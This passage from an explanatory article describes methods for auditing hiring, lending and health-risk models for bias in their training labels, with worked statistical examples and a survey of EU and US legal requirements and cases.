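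A high separation difference also doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. The labels in the Adult dataset are incomes, and it may be harder to predict which unmarried people earn a lot.

The measure can also miss a plausible kind of prejudice. Suppose a loan officer scores every file from 0 to 100 and approves people in group A who score above 50, but people in group B only if they score above 70. A model that is given each applicant's group and learns both rules will rank every approved person above every refused one. All four probabilities are then 1 and the separation difference is zero, even though the officer holds group B to a higher standard.

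### Newer checks on labels and samples

Gulamali and colleagues offer a data audit, AEquity, that can help a developer choose between possible labels. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and tries to reconstruct it. AEquity estimates how many records of a group the model needs to learn from, based on how the reconstruction error falls as the number of records grows. If this estimate differs greatly between groups of people with the same label, the label may not mean the same thing in both groups.

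A test of this method on the health-cost data used 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available. When total cost defined high risk, the results for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the number of active chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was not statistically significant. The developer could therefore have had a warning about using cost as a label by auditing a small sample before training the full model.

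However, Gulamali and colleagues already knew which label was biased. Their rule is to choose the label for which the groups look most alike, and that could be the wrong choice if a disease really takes different forms in the two groups. They intend the method to detect when more data or a different label is needed. When they used it to decide which chest X-rays to collect, the gaps in accuracy between groups shrank by 29 to 96.5 per cent, depending on the diagnosis.

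Another audit checks whether the labelled cases represent the population. De Paolis Kaluza, Jain and Radivojac (2023), in *An Approach to Identifying and Quantifying Bias in Biomedical Data*, compare the labelled cases with a representative set of unlabelled ones. They assume that both sets contain the same clusters of people in different proportions, and estimate what the positive cases in the unlabelled set look like. The resulting score runs from 0.5, when those positives are indistinguishable from the labelled positives, to 1, when the two groups don't overlap.

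For example, suppose half of the people who would repay are salaried and half are self-employed, but 80 per cent of the recorded repayers are salaried. If the two groups are completely distinct, the result is 0.65. A bank could use all its applicants as the unlabelled set, but the test would detect only selection on recorded features. If loan officers chose people who made a good impression and the files don't record that, the test can miss it.

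### An order of tests

A developer can begin, before there is a model, by finding out what event each label records, who decided it, and whose outcomes are missing. This would have shown that the label in the health-cost case depended on access to care and that the label at Earnest was an earlier decision. Comparing several possible labels for the same people also helps. These checks can reveal a likely bias and its direction, but not how much the bias will change the model's decisions.

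The next step is to measure proxy strength, which is how well the model's inputs predict group membership. A high score is a warning, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information or that the labels are wrong. Even when the score is low, false labels can harm both groups equally.

The most informative test compares the model's errors across groups, using outcomes that someone has checked independently. A hospital might ask doctors to assess a random sample of patients without seeing the patients' costs or the model's scores. The sample must include people the model would refuse, because they may be the ones it harms. A bank could lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them will default.

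The number of checked cases limits what this test can find. If a model accepts about 80 per cent of deserving people in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error for the true positive rate gap is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n),

where n is the number of deserving people checked in each group.

| Deserving people checked per group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±16 points |
| 200 | ±8 points |
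| 800 | ±4 points |

Fifty cases per group would be enough to detect the 40-point gap in the hospital example, but not a gap of 10 points. The test also doesn't show why a gap exists. Doctors may share the prejudices in the records, so it helps to use an objective measure, such as a blood test, where one exists.

The developer can then add known amounts of bias to the training labels, retrain the model and measure its response on the checked outcomes. Suppose a bank's model accepts 48 per cent of applicants from group B. When 10 per cent of the group's positive labels are flipped, it accepts 46 per cent, but when 20 per cent are flipped, it accepts only 22 per cent. The sudden drop means a little more prejudice in next year's records could cause the model to reject many more applicants. It's worth flipping labels at random in one version and only those of borderline applicants in another,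 since real prejudice may fall mostly on doubtful cases. This test measures how sensitive the model is to added bias, not how much bias the records already contain.

Finally, the developer should repeat the training with different random seeds and different divisions of the data. In Ceccon and colleagues' German credit data, the original gap between age groups averaged 7 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 13. Each test set holds a tenth of the 1,000 people, so it would typically include only about 11 young people who are good risks, and changing one decision would shift their true positive rate by about 9 points. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the young people's positive labels, the average gap rose from 7 to 10 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the increase could be due to chance. Repeated runs show how much a result varies,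 but they can't remove an error present in every run, such as a false label.

### When nobody recorded the group

Most of these tests need the protected attribute, which many organisations don't have. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages. Earnest's settlement requires annual tests for unfair lending, but the list of data the company must keep about each application doesn't mention race. The list includes repayment history only for approved applicants who took the loan, so Earnest will also face the problem of selective labels.

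A developer can guess people's groups from names or addresses, but wrong guesses can hide part of the gap between groups. Suppose a model accepts 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and a fifth of the people placed in each group belong to the other. The apparent acceptance rates are 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 per cent and 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 per cent, so a 20-point gap looks like 12 points. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. If the model also uses addresses, its acceptance rates may differ most between the people whom the developer places correctly, and the apparent gap could then be larger than the real one.

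Another option is to submit two applications to the model that differ only in a name or some other sign of group membership. This requires no data on applicants' groups or true outcomes. Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend such comparisons but warn that they can understate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name. In the health-cost case, the bias was in what the model predicted, so changing only a patient's name would not have revealed it if the model never used names.

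### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act governs data for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" (quoted in Ceccon et al.) and take steps to prevent and correct them. As adopted in 2024, the Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

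The Act does not specify how to measure bias or how large a gap is acceptable. Ceccon and colleagues note that recent regulation does not define how a developer should demonstrate enough effort, and they suggest that bias profiles could become part of the required documentation. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so the original date may no longer apply.

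In the United States, cases like these rely mainly on older laws against discrimination and unfair business practices. Massachusetts used its consumer protection law and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act against Earnest. The law firm Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the resulting settlement as an example of states acting while the federal government scales back enforcement. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair lending every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.

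In the Workday case, the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to sue together, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. Courts disagree on whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring disparate impact claims. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't, while the district court now hearing the Workday case held in 2017 that it does.

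American employers also have a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Kusner and Loftus explain as requiring each group's acceptance rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. In the hospital example, the model that copies the records picks 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, so group B's rate is only 60 per cent of group A's. The model would fail this check despite matching the cost records perfectly, because the check doesn't treat those records as the right answers. For the same reason, the check can flag an accurate model when the groups really differ.

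Some states and cities have added rules for hiring software. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Employers there therefore have good reason to ask for the vendor's test results before using the software.
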